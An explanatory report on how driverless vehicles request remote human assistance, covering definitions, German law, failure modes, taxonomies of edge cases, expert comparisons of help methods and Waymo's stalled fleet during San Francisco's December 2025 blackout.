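# Rare driving situations that make automated vehicles ask for remote assistance

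## How an automated vehicle asks for help

Remote assistance is help that a person in a control centre gives, over a mobile network, to a vehicle with no driver on board. The vehicle keeps driving itself. The person supplies a fact, a choice or an approval, then moves on to the next vehicle that needs help. In February and March 2026, seven American companies described how they organise this work in letters answering questions from Senator Edward Markey. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares remote assistance for Aurora's driverless trucks to the advice a dispatcher gives a human truck driver. Waymo, whose fleet of about 3,000 robotaxis gave over 400,000 rides a week at the time, objects to a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. According to *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026), the company's staff watch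 no vehicle continuously and respond only when one sends a question.

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE International. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes its clauses. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together drive the vehicle without a human driver. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and perhaps hours of the day. The operator is the company that runs the fleet. The remote assistant is the person who answers the ADS from the control centre. Waymo calls this person an agent, Aurora a specialist, and the robotaxi company Zoox a tactician. A request is the message in which the ADS asks the remote assistant for information,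 a choice or a confirmation.

### A lane closed by cones

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an outline of the company's system, uses as its ordinary case a robotaxi approaching a building site where workers have set out traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The cones might close the left lane or shift both lanes sideways, and the sensor data fit either reading, so a software module returns an uncertain result. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the point where human judgement comes in, with a person supporting the part of the processing chain that fails or gives an uncertain result.

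The vehicle has to keep the risk low while it waits for an answer. A vehicle run by Motional, another robotaxi developer, comes to a safe stop and then sends its request with a description of the scene and a proposed plan, according to Motional's letter to Markey. A Waymo vehicle may also stop, but it can keep moving, and its ADS continues to make driving decisions from new sensor data. Sometimes that data resolves the question, for example when the car moves forward and detects that the cones form a taper.

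If the trip cannot or should not continue, the ADS brings the vehicle into a minimal risk condition, which J3016 describes as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. A Bundestag committee worded the German legal definition more strictly, requiring the vehicle to stop in the safest place it can and switch on its hazard lights. The stricter wording makes sense because a stopped vehicle can still be unsafe. Several members of Brettin's team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how fast the following driver reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, straight-line braking was an unsafe fallback.

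The vehicle sends its request to the control centre. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, and software assigns each request to a free assistant with a certificate for that type of request. The assistant sees live video from the vehicle's outside cameras beside a three-dimensional drawing of what the ADS has detected around it, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The assistant then receives a question with a short answer, such as which lane a set of cones closes. Waymo says assistants answer requests within seconds on average.

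The ADS compares the answer with current sensor data, then acts on it, delays it or refuses it. Waymo describes one of its own videos, in which a remote assistant suggested a route but the ADS waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the remote assistant again proposed that it merge, and it did. May Mobility, a shuttle company, told Markey that its ADS can also reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. If no advice gets the vehicle moving, the operator sends someone to drive or tow it away, which is called retrieval.

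Odd cones are a mild example of what engineers call an edge case. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about thirty years, argues in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026) that an edge case is anything the system's training did not cover well enough, however rare or common it seems to people. It can be something as unusual as an elephant on an American city street, but it can also be people dressed in yellow, a pedestrian who stands still while travelling at 20 miles per hour, or an ordinary stop sign that somebody is holding on a stick.

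By this definition, the list of edge cases changes as the software changes. Motional says that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and that the figure is about 6% after improvements to lane changing and avoidance. Motional does not give the total number of interactions, so these percentages show a change in the reasons for requests but not how often requests occur.

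### Advice and remote driving

J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle when its automated driving system "encounters a situation it cannot manage", so that the trip can continue. The same standard defines remote driving as a person elsewhere doing some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating.

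Remote assistance and remote driving are hard to tell apart in intermediate cases. Shi and colleagues distinguish them by which stage of the ADS receives the person's input, regardless of the person's job title or equipment. They divide an ADS into three stages: Sense, where it interprets sensor data; Plan, where it chooses a behaviour and a path; and Act, where controllers turn the path into movements of the steering, throttle and brakes. A message such as "the left lane is closed" enters at Sense, and a proposed path around traffic cones enters at Plan. Both are remote assistance, because the ADS still has to turn them into motion and can reject them. A steering angle sent straight to the controllers enters at Act, which makes it remote driving.

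The test is useful partly because some of its results look odd. For example, a person could sit at a steering wheel and pedals and still only be assisting. Shi and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. The person steers straight over it on the screen, and the software treats this as confirmation that nothing is there, without passing on any steering commands.

By the same test, Tesla goes beyond remote assistance. It told Markey in a letter that its staff can take direct control of a vehicle as a last resort. They can begin only when the vehicle is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the system caps the speed at 10. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Zoox and Waymo all rule out remote driving, but Waymo has built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained person prompts the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour with the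 steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training. Whether the tool counts as remote driving would depend on which part of the ADS receives the prompt, and Waymo's description does not make that clear.

In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman argues that too much depends on the distinction between remote driving and remote assistance. The example is a trolley on a fixed track, where the only task is to stop and go at traffic lights. A person on board who does this with two pedals is plainly its driver, and remains its driver after moving to a distant office and using "stop" and "go" buttons instead. Next, software takes over most lights and puts a question on the person's screen only when it cannot reliably tell whether a light is red or green. The button press then goes through a machine-learning system that, because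 of its training, practically always follows it. Finally, the company changes the person's job title to remote assistant and claims that nobody is driving, although this last step changes nothing technical.

Shi and colleagues could accept this whole argument and keep their definitions, because their test determines who carries out the manoeuvre. Koopman is concerned with who caused it, which is often more useful to know for safety. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question can put a vehicle in the middle of a junction without anyone touching a steering control.

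### What German law allows

Germany's Road Traffic Act has covered remote assistance since 2021. It requires a "technical supervisor", a natural person whose role corresponds to that of the remote assistant. As Shi and colleagues summarise the rules, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition whenever it reaches its system limits or the edge of its licensed area, or when it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It then informs the supervisor, who approves a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed or suggests another. The vehicle must still check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would put anyone at risk. Nobody has to watch the vehicle continuously.

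In 2023, remote assistance was the only kind of remote operation that Germany permitted on public roads, and the law did not allow any intervention to be time-critical, according to *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023). An ordinance of July 2025, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), now also permits remote driving. It took effect on 1 December 2025 for five years, according to *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* by the law firm CMS.

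The ordinance requires the vehicle to have its own approval and to drive only in an area that the authorities have approved for it. The remote driver and the equipment must both be physically in Germany. The law treats that person as the driver whenever they are steering or should be steering. The ordinance does not change the 2021 provisions on automated vehicles and technical supervisors, so a driverless taxi in Germany still requests advice under those rules.

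### Where the sequence can break

Koopman breaks safe handling of an edge case into five steps, each of which can fail and depends on the ones before it. First, the AI detects the edge case and reduces the risk. Second, it calls for help over a reliable connection. Third, a skilled person is available, with a system for prioritizing calls. Fourth, that person comes to understand the scene. Fifth, the person has the authority to act or can pass the problem to someone who does.

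Detection is the hardest part to safeguard because when it fails, the vehicle sends no request. In an unrecognised situation, the ADS mistakes an edge case for an ordinary scene and drives on, and the control centre has no reason to look. The case to study is the closed freeway lanes that automated vehicles met in California in 2026. A vehicle can also detect the problem but fail at the second half of the step, reducing the risk. In October 2023, a pedestrian was trapped under a Cruise robotaxi after a collision. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* recounts that the robotaxi sent a crash alert to its centre but began to pull over without waiting for a response, dragging her along.

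The message may also fail to get through. Aurora says its trucks would then pull off the freeway, and Waymo says its cars would keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. Brettin and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a person has guided the vehicle into a construction site outside its ODD and the connection fails halfway through. The ADS may then be unable to stop safely on its own, because it wasn't designed for those conditions. A power failure like San Francisco's in December 2025 could disrupt connections across a city, because it can affect mobile masts as well as traffic signals.

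The same power failure is the main example of the third weakness, that no remote assistant is free. When signals go dark across much of a city, vehicles send many requests for help at about the same time, more than a staff of the usual size can handle at once.

A remote assistant joins a scene partway through, without having seen the previous minute. Koopman notes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that the assistant also needs time to turn away from the last task and take in the new one. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo vehicle approached a stopped school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The bus had its red lights on and its stop signs out, but the assistant answered no, and the vehicle drove past.

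Authority, the last of Koopman's steps, matters most at emergency scenes. When a police officer wants an automated vehicle moved, the remote assistant may be allowed to suggest a path to the vehicle but not to discuss the scene with the officer. Waymo reserves contact with law enforcement for a senior group, its Event Response Team, so an assistant may have to transfer an ordinary request to that team before anyone can speak with the officer.

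The Austin case is also an example of a vehicle accepting bad advice, a failure that Koopman treats separately from his five steps. Every operator that wrote to Markey about advice stressed some safeguard against this, and Waymo's video shows the safeguard working when a cyclist is in the proposed path. The sensors can detect a cyclist whatever the remote assistant advises. But when the ADS asks whether a bus has its signals on or whether a light is red, it does so because its own reading is doubtful, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The safeguard is therefore weakest for the questions where a wrong answer does the most direct harm. An earlier case occurred in January 2024, when a Waymo vehicle went through a red light after an incorrect command from a remote assistant. A moped rider, apparently reacting to the car, lost control and fell, though no injuries were reported.

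### Requests that signal no danger

Most requests for help are not near misses, and many are confirmation checks, in which the vehicle already has a plan and a person only approves it. May Mobility's remote assistants, for example, can approve a driving choice that the vehicle proposes when it goes beyond its pre-approved behaviour. Waymo's vehicles send requests in ambiguous situations even when the ADS could confidently proceed, which the company describes as a helpful redundancy. This practice is broader than the remote assistance described in J3016, which is for situations that the ADS cannot manage.

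Some requests have nothing to do with traffic. According to Waymo, its remote assistants check whether a car is occupied or clean, and also suggest paths around obstacles. A total count of requests that doesn't separate them by type would therefore combine cabin checks with driving problems.

Waymo also says that a "vast majority" of requests resolve themselves before a person answers, and it made much the same claim in 2024. This is plausible because streets change quickly, but outsiders cannot check it. Waymo publishes no figure and told Markey that the frequency of requests is a trade secret, although it did say that the rate per mile has fallen materially over time. The inspection company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025. Waymo says the audit examined training, procedures and whether the work fits the definition of remote assistance, but its description does not mention a count of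 requests that resolved themselves.

Despite his criticism, Koopman agrees that asking for help does not mean the technology has failed. He expects any useful automated driving system to meet situations it was not trained for, and he considers a safe way of asking for help a feature. But even a harmless request takes up a remote assistant's attention. While the assistant spends a few seconds approving a plan that the vehicle could have carried out alone, they can't help another vehicle that has stopped across a junction.

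## The situations that lead to a request and the help each one needs

The time a remote assistant spends on a request depends largely on what stopped the vehicle. The assistant can indicate which lane a row of cones closes with one click. Finding a way through a large building site takes longer, and if a passenger has left a door open, someone at the car has to close it.

An ADS can get into difficulty in three ways. It may misperceive the scene, for example by missing a lane or detecting an obstacle that isn't there. It may perceive the scene correctly but be unable to predict what other people will do. Or it may have to choose between rules, because a sign and a police officer contradict each other or because the only way forward breaks a traffic law.

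### Seven kinds of situation

Construction, closures and debris change a road after the operator has mapped it. Many automated vehicles rely on a high-definition map, a stored model of the street that includes each lane, and after a change the sensors detect a layout that differs from the map. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) describes a perception problem in which a vehicle stops at an unmapped construction site because it cannot detect the lanes marked out by cones. A closure can also raise a question about traffic rules, since cones may direct traffic across a line that drivers are not normally allowed to cross.

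The failed infrastructure in these situations is mostly traffic signals. *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* (Jacobs) reports that Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The ADS still has to recognize that the signal is not working, rather than hidden by glare or a tall vehicle, and then predict whether drivers on the cross street will stop. Elsewhere, entering a junction with a broken light may need a human in order to comply with regulations, according to *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tener and Lanir, 2024).

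People can also overrule working signs and signals. *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, England, send traffic through the car parks during congestion to make room for a longer queue. An ADS first has to perceive that a person in a reflective jacket is directing traffic. It then has to decide whether to follow the marshal or a painted arrow, which depends on whether the marshal has the authority to give the instruction.

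Emergency scenes combine all three difficulties. Fallen wires are hard to detect, responders step into traffic without looking, and an ambulance may need the space where a cautious vehicle would stop. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) cites testimony to California legislators about driverless cars that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. The paper also argues that stopping, the standard response to uncertainty, shifts the problem to other people when the vehicle blocks their way.

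Floods, smoke, snow and crowds make an ordinary street unusual. Bad weather mainly affects perception. In one of Brecht's examples, bad weather makes the ADS detect an object that doesn't exist, so the vehicle blocks a one-way street. A camera image can show floodwater but not how deep it is. A crowd leaving a concert is hard to predict, because even if the sensors detect every person, the ADS has no good estimate of who will step off the kerb next.

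Some objects and road users are ambiguous even in good weather. Tener and Lanir mention a flying plastic bag that an ADS cannot distinguish from a sliding rock. The Birmingham staff described an unattended horse standing in the road and a forklift truck driving towards oncoming traffic on the wrong side. The ADS has trouble perceiving what the bag is, but even if it identifies the horse correctly, it still has to predict where the horse will go.

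The last kind of situation concerns the vehicle's own state. Dirt on a camera causes perception problems, and the remote assistant may see no better through the same camera. An open door fits none of the three difficulties, because the sensor reading is correct and the remedy is obvious, but the car can't close the door itself.

### How researchers built their lists

For *What if the Automation Fails?*, Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues (2021) observed and interviewed public transport control-centre staff in Hamburg and Braunschweig, and reanalysed videos from a European project that had demonstrated automated vehicles in five cities. They also interviewed three people who had worked on board automated shuttles in Hamburg, asking about incidents and malfunctions. Four researchers discussed the resulting classification, which has four main categories: the vehicle, the remote workstation, the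 interaction partners and the environment.

This scheme describes the remote assistant's job more than the vehicle's difficulty. When a shuttle passenger makes an emergency call, for example, it records that the remote staff have a monitoring task and must deal with both the passengers and the ambulance service. This helps with designing a workstation, but none of the four main categories covers why the ADS needed help. The team had more than 150 scenarios and had not yet checked how often each one occurs or how much it matters for safety. According to Medojevic and colleagues, a catalogue the team published in 2022 contained 74 scenarios.

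Tener and Lanir, at the University of Haifa, asked experts about causes more directly. For *Driving from a Distance* (2022), they observed teleoperation sessions and interviewed 14 experts, but their subject was how hard it is to drive a vehicle without sitting in it. Their list of situations appeared in *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), again from interviews with 14 experts, who worked for car companies, start-ups and universities and had 20.3 years of experience on average. The researchers sorted the answers into eight categories and counted how often each came up:

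| Category | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Road obstacles | 40 |
| Road infrastructure | 35 |
| Technical problems | 32 |
| Weather | 22 |
| Interaction with people | 19 |
| Road surface | 16 |
| Complex traffic | 15 |
| Rules and regulations | 11 |

These are counts of remarks in interviews, so a subject that comes readily to mind gets a high count even if it rarely stops a vehicle. The infrastructure and technical totals also don't match their subcategories, which add up to 39 and 30 respectively. The list is therefore better evidence of the range of situations than of their frequency.

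Medojevic and colleagues held two group interviews of about an hour each with 13 staff of the Birmingham exhibition centre, where an automated shuttle was due to run. The participants were traffic safety staff, bus drivers, event managers and marshals with three to nine years of experience, none of whom had worked with automated vehicles in a control centre. They stuck notes on a map of the route to show where things happen. The researchers chose them because good safety staff prevent accidents, and prevented accidents don't appear in crash data.

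The interviews produced 105 scenarios, which the researchers labelled by whether they would challenge the vehicle's perception, manoeuvring or decisions. Only 18 had a single label, 59 had two and 28 had all three. Perception was among the labels for 92. Since most scenarios involved more than one type of difficulty, the labels used for the seven kinds above mark only the main one. However, the scenarios come from a private site with unusual rules. For example, its control centre can suspend all transport when a member of the royal family lands at the nearby airport. The labels are also predictions about what would trouble an ADS, because nobody tested the scenarios on one.

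Tandon and colleagues compiled a table of 11 entries on real incidents from news reports, a legislative hearing and city documents. They labelled each entry as a failure of perception, planning or control, and gave seven entries two labels. They warn that the sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. One entry concerns a food delivery robot and another summarises repeated stops by many vehicles, so the table can't be used to calculate reliable percentages.

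Another weakness of the labels is that the researchers had to infer from public accounts what went wrong inside the software. Two entries describe cars that obstructed emergency services responding to shootings. The cars behaved in much the same way, but the table attributes one case to control and planning and the other to perception and planning. A car that stops in front of an ambulance may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and found nowhere to go, and only the operator's records could show which.

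California's records of test vehicles cover far more events. They list disengagements, moments when the ADS stops driving and, in a test car, the person on board takes over. Brecht and colleagues draw on an analysis of 2,629 disengagements reported between December 2020 and November 2021. In that analysis, the two largest causes were object detection, with 708 disengagements, and path planning, with 669. Lane detection caused another 157. The reports seldom contain enough detail to reconstruct the scene, and the totals vary with the method of analysis. The data are also old, given that the software's difficulties can change as quickly as Motional's did after 2022.

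None of these sources shows how often each kind of situation leads to a request in a driverless fleet today. The operators have that information, but all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

### A lorry beside a solid line

Research groups use many different names for the forms of help, which led Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) to propose a common classification ordered by complexity. The forms are easier to compare using a single example. A lorry has double-parked to unload on a road with a solid centre line, and the automated vehicle behind it cannot pass without crossing the line. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) page *Remote Assistance* gives crossing the line to pass as an example of what remote assistants help with.

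The ADS has perceived the lorry and the solid line correctly. It has to predict whether the lorry is about to move, but its main difficulty is that it can only wait indefinitely or break the rule against crossing the line. Under Germany's 2021 law, it has to stop here and inform its technical supervisor.

The quickest help is a confirmation check, in which a remote assistant approves or rejects the vehicle's plan. If a parked lorry blocks the lane, for example, the plan may be to wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic, cross the centre line and return to the lane beyond the lorry. The screen shows only this plan, so the assistant has to spot any problem with it unprompted, such as a second lorry parked further on.

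The ADS can also offer several paths. Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023), in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, describe a system that does this in stages. It adds the lorry to its map as an obstacle, then temporarily opens areas that are normally outside its ODD, such as bus lanes, parking areas, pavements and the far side of a solid line. Next it searches for up to three routes, because a longer list could overwhelm the person choosing. It ranks the routes by adding up a cost for each section of road:

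cost = w₁ × distance + w₂ ÷ preference

Engineers assign each type of area a preference, a number that is higher for areas they would rather have the vehicle use. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much a route's length matters relative to its preference. In an invented example, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 20. A route over the pavement is 30 metres long with a preference of 4, so its total is 30 + 5 = 35. A route across the solid line is 25 metres long with a preference of 1, so its total is 25 + 20 = 45. The software recommends the pavement because its total is lower.

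In their simulation, Majstorović and Diermeyer ranked pavements above solid lines, so the system could propose driving on the pavement before crossing a solid line. A remote assistant who sees people walking on the pavement can choose the other path. Before the assistant sees the routes, a second planning stage turns each one into a path that the car can physically steer, and the system states which restriction each path would lift. The assistant takes responsibility for the legality of crossing the line. The automated driving system remains responsible for driving safely, and can stop and ask again at any point.

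If none of the proposed paths is suitable, the remote assistant can draw one by placing waypoints that lead around the lorry and back into the lane. The ADS checks the waypoints and works out how to steer and when to accelerate. Zoox, Cruise and Motional have demonstrated versions of this on public roads. Drawing a path gives the assistant more freedom than choosing one from a menu, but it takes longer and often makes the vehicle stop and start.

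Correcting what the vehicle perceives is a less obvious remedy here. Engineers developed it for false detections, where the person removes an obstacle that does not exist. Removing a real lorry from the vehicle's model of the street would risk a collision, but the remote assistant could change the lorry's status from waiting to parked, or mark part of the oncoming lane as available, and let the ADS plan its own way past. Brecht and colleagues consider such changes to maps and drivable areas a possible extension of the method, but do not specify how long a correction should last. For the lorry, it would have to expire as soon as the car is back in its own lane, or the ADS might keep treating the oncoming lane as free.

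In remote driving, the person doesn't have to give the ADS information about the situation. Under direct control, the person watches the video and steers around the lorry with a wheel and pedals, but network delays make both the video and the vehicle's response slightly late. Shared control adds software that overrides any input that would cause a collision, such as pulling out in front of an oncoming van. With trajectory guidance, the person defines the exact course in advance and the vehicle follows it. This makes network delays matter less but leaves little opportunity to react if the van appears during the manoeuvre.

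When a lorry blocks the street, sending someone to retrieve the automated vehicle would take so long that the lorry might well have left by the time they arrived. Waiting or taking another street is often better. Tener and Lanir's 2023 study lists 38 possible commands for remote assistants, including waiting in a safe place, turning around, finding an alternative path and "call a tow truck".

### What eight experts preferred

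Before 2024, researchers had compared direct control with some of the other forms of help. Experiments had found that shared control could reduce collisions and that correcting perception demanded less mental effort than driving. But researchers had not compared the other forms with each other, so Brecht and colleagues invited eight experts from research institutes and companies to a workshop at the Technical University of Munich. The experts' backgrounds ranged from psychology to mechanical engineering.

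The experts watched simulated videos of five situations, including the double-parked vehicle beside a solid line. For each situation, they had 20 minutes to rate six methods of help on a five-point scale, then ten minutes for discussion. They rated how long the task would take, how much risk a human mistake would cause, how well the method would cope with an unstable network, how much control the person would have, and how much mental effort it would demand. The organisers devised their own measure of human mistakes because standard crash measures would have given every method the same score, since the car follows the same path whichever method the person uses.

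Correcting perception came first for speed, network robustness and low mental effort. Choosing a proposed path came first for limiting the harm from a human mistake. Direct control came last on all of these but first for control, because it is the only method in which the person acts directly on the steering and brakes. The experts also ranked the six methods for each situation, with 1 as the best:

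| Situation | Correcting perception | Choosing a proposed path | Drawing waypoints | Shared control | Direct control | Trajectory guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False obstacle in bad weather | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Unmapped roadworks | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Badly parked car at a junction | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Double-parked vehicle, solid line | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Left turn through busy traffic | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

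Shared control works best for the busy left turn, where someone has to judge a gap in moving traffic. It works worst for the false obstacle, probably because the software meant to prevent collisions would also stop the person from driving through an object that exists only in the vehicle's perception. Correcting perception works best for the false obstacle and worst for the left turn. Half of the experts thought it could not solve the left turn at all, since the ADS has already perceived the traffic correctly.

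In a separate overall vote, shared control came first, with correcting perception and choosing a path tied for second. The study recommends that a control centre have all three, because remote assistance works best when a problem is clearly visible, confined to a small area and not moving, or when the person can stand in for one function of the ADS. Remote driving works better when the scene changes during the manoeuvre, when the vehicle has to negotiate with other road users, or when a long or obscured stretch would need many separate decisions.

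The experts judged the six methods from schematic explanations without using any of them, so different people may have imagined different versions. The panel included no fleet managers, and the rankings do not show whether first and second place were close. The workshop left out confirmation checks and retrieval, so neither can be compared with the other methods. The workshop is reasonable evidence that no single form of help suits every situation, but much weaker evidence for the exact ranking.

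The general distinction is still useful for most of the seven kinds of situation. If the ADS has mistaken a plastic bag for a rock, the remote assistant should correct what it perceives. For debris or a double-parked lorry, the assistant can choose a path. If a traffic signal is dark, the assistant can confirm this, but the ADS has to judge the cross traffic because the video reaches the control centre late. The assistant can turn a police officer's gesture into a short instruction, such as "Yield to the policeman" from Tener and Lanir's list. At an emergency scene, the assistant may need to provide a path out of the way and talk to the crew.

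In floods and thick smoke, the remote assistant has the same limited view as the vehicle because they see the scene through its cameras. They can't measure the depth of water from a video any better than the ADS can. Medojevic and colleagues point out more generally that a situation beyond the vehicle's abilities may also be beyond the remote assistant's. In floods or smoke, it is often best to wait somewhere safe or choose another route, which requires information from outside the vehicle.

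Most American operators rule out remote driving, so they have not adopted the full set that Brecht and colleagues recommend. Their ADS must manage a busy left turn alone or avoid it by taking a different route.

### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla is the exception because its staff can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. That is fast enough to pass a parked lorry or clear a junction, but turning across busy traffic at that speed requires a long gap. Tesla's tool is therefore least suitable for these turns, the situation in which the Munich experts most favoured remote driving.

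The limit makes sense because a slower car covers less distance before the remote driver can react. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and 4 metres at 30, though even 1.3 metres is enough to hit a pedestrian standing close to the car.

It is harder to judge how well the arrangement works in practice, because Tesla gave Markey's office no average or worst-case figure for its connection delay and declined to say how often its staff intervene. The Senate report calls that refusal especially concerning because Tesla's staff may drive the car themselves. The report contains no crash record for this kind of driving, so the speed limit is the only safeguard it describes that an outsider can assess.

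### Sending someone to the car

A door left ajar needs someone at the car to close it, because neither advice nor remote driving can. A Waymo car will not set off if a sensor detects that a door is only partly latched, and a remote assistant can only ask someone nearby to push it shut. If the passenger has already walked away, Waymo has to send someone. Jacobs, drawing on reporting by the *Washington Post*, says the company finds this person through Honk, an app for towing firms. Drivers in Los Angeles receive about $22 to $24 for closing a door and $60 to $80 for a tow.

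One towing firm in Inglewood, near Los Angeles, gets up to three such calls a week. Waymo says that door problems are "not too common", and one firm's calls are little evidence of how often they happen across the whole fleet. The owner of another Los Angeles firm says her staff can spend ten minutes to an hour just looking for the vehicle, whereas Waymo says its remote assistants answer requests within seconds on average. Some streets are also too narrow for a full-size tow truck.

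Retrieval also depends on contractors who can turn down the work. During San Francisco's power outage in December 2025, the manager of one towing company declined jobs because Waymo offered less than the $250 he usually charges to move an all-wheel-drive car. He also thought the exterior sensors made damage more likely.

Keith Chen, an economist and former head of research at Uber, suggests the cheaper options of paying nearby Uber and Lyft drivers to close doors or giving passengers a discount for closing them. Waymo is testing a vehicle, built by the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr, whose sliding doors open and close automatically. The automatic doors should prevent most of these requests, though a jammed seatbelt or an empty battery will still need a person at the car.

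## Dark traffic signals in San Francisco, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. Traffic signals went dark, and by evening Waymo's robotaxis were sending confirmation checks faster than its remote assistants could answer them. Cars waiting for an answer stood at junctions with their hazard lights on. A remote assistant can normally answer these simple checks quickly, but too many cars were sending them at the same time.

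The most complete records are two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. The city responded two weeks later with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the transport agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency management departments. The two accounts agree on most of the evening but differ on when the trouble began.

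### The afternoon and evening

Waymo noticed the first dark signals around noon. *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (ThaiCERT, 2025) puts the main power failure at about 1:09 pm. Waymo said that during the first few hours its cars had no notable difficulty treating these signals as four-way stops, where vehicles stop and then take turns.

The city's records show earlier problems. When the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, a Waymo car was blocking traffic there, and firefighters had to move it to make room for other crews. From roughly 3 pm, emergency dispatchers were calling Waymo's phone line for first responders. Mary Ellen Carroll, director of the Department of Emergency Management, said at a city hearing in March 2026 that problems with the fleet began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both accounts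 could be accurate, because Waymo's statement covers only how its cars handled dark signals, and stopping beside a fire is a different problem. Even so, the company was getting calls about its cars some two hours before the backlog formed.

Waymo began returning some cars to its depots at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power, but it continued to carry passengers. At 4 pm it told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it was still serving the city and monitoring the situation, as the newspaper recounts in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026).

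At about 5 pm, the number of confirmation checks rose well above usual. Answers took longer, and some cars stayed where they were. Waymo did not explain in its filing why cars that had crossed dark junctions all afternoon began sending so many requests then. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that the blackout's scale and duration had combined with the system's cautious approach to fully dark signals. Night was also falling, and a ride-hailing driver told the commission that he had been stuck behind a stalled Waymo car in heavy rain. Poor visibility may have added to the requests, although Waymo does not list it as a cause.

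Emergency crews encountered the stalled cars within minutes. At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo car blocked it on the way. The city called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

At 5:32 pm, firefighters were on their way to a fire near Grant Avenue. The city sent automated vehicle companies two messages to avoid the area, but a Waymo car blocked the avenue completely and delayed one of the fire units. A dispatcher who called about it at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. By then Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the car.

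Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and announced this a little after 7 pm, according to Mission Local (2025). The suspension stopped new bookings but could not clear the streets at once. Some cars still had passengers, and Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the hearing that the company's protocol is to take riders to their destinations. Empty cars also had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a place to park. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. At 8:24 pm, Mawakana wrote to the mayor that all the locations he had listed were clear. Rides resumed on Sunday afternoon, except in areas still without power.

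### What the figures count

Waymo reports that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and that they had 1,593 stoppages there. The commission defines a stoppage as a halt of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Each halt counts separately. The average was 1.9 per vehicle, though some vehicles may have had none and others several.

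Some accounts give the number of stoppages as the number of stopped vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and a hearing summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes over 1,500 as stalled. That would be far more cars than Waymo had in the affected area. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the fleet for the whole Bay Area at just over 800.

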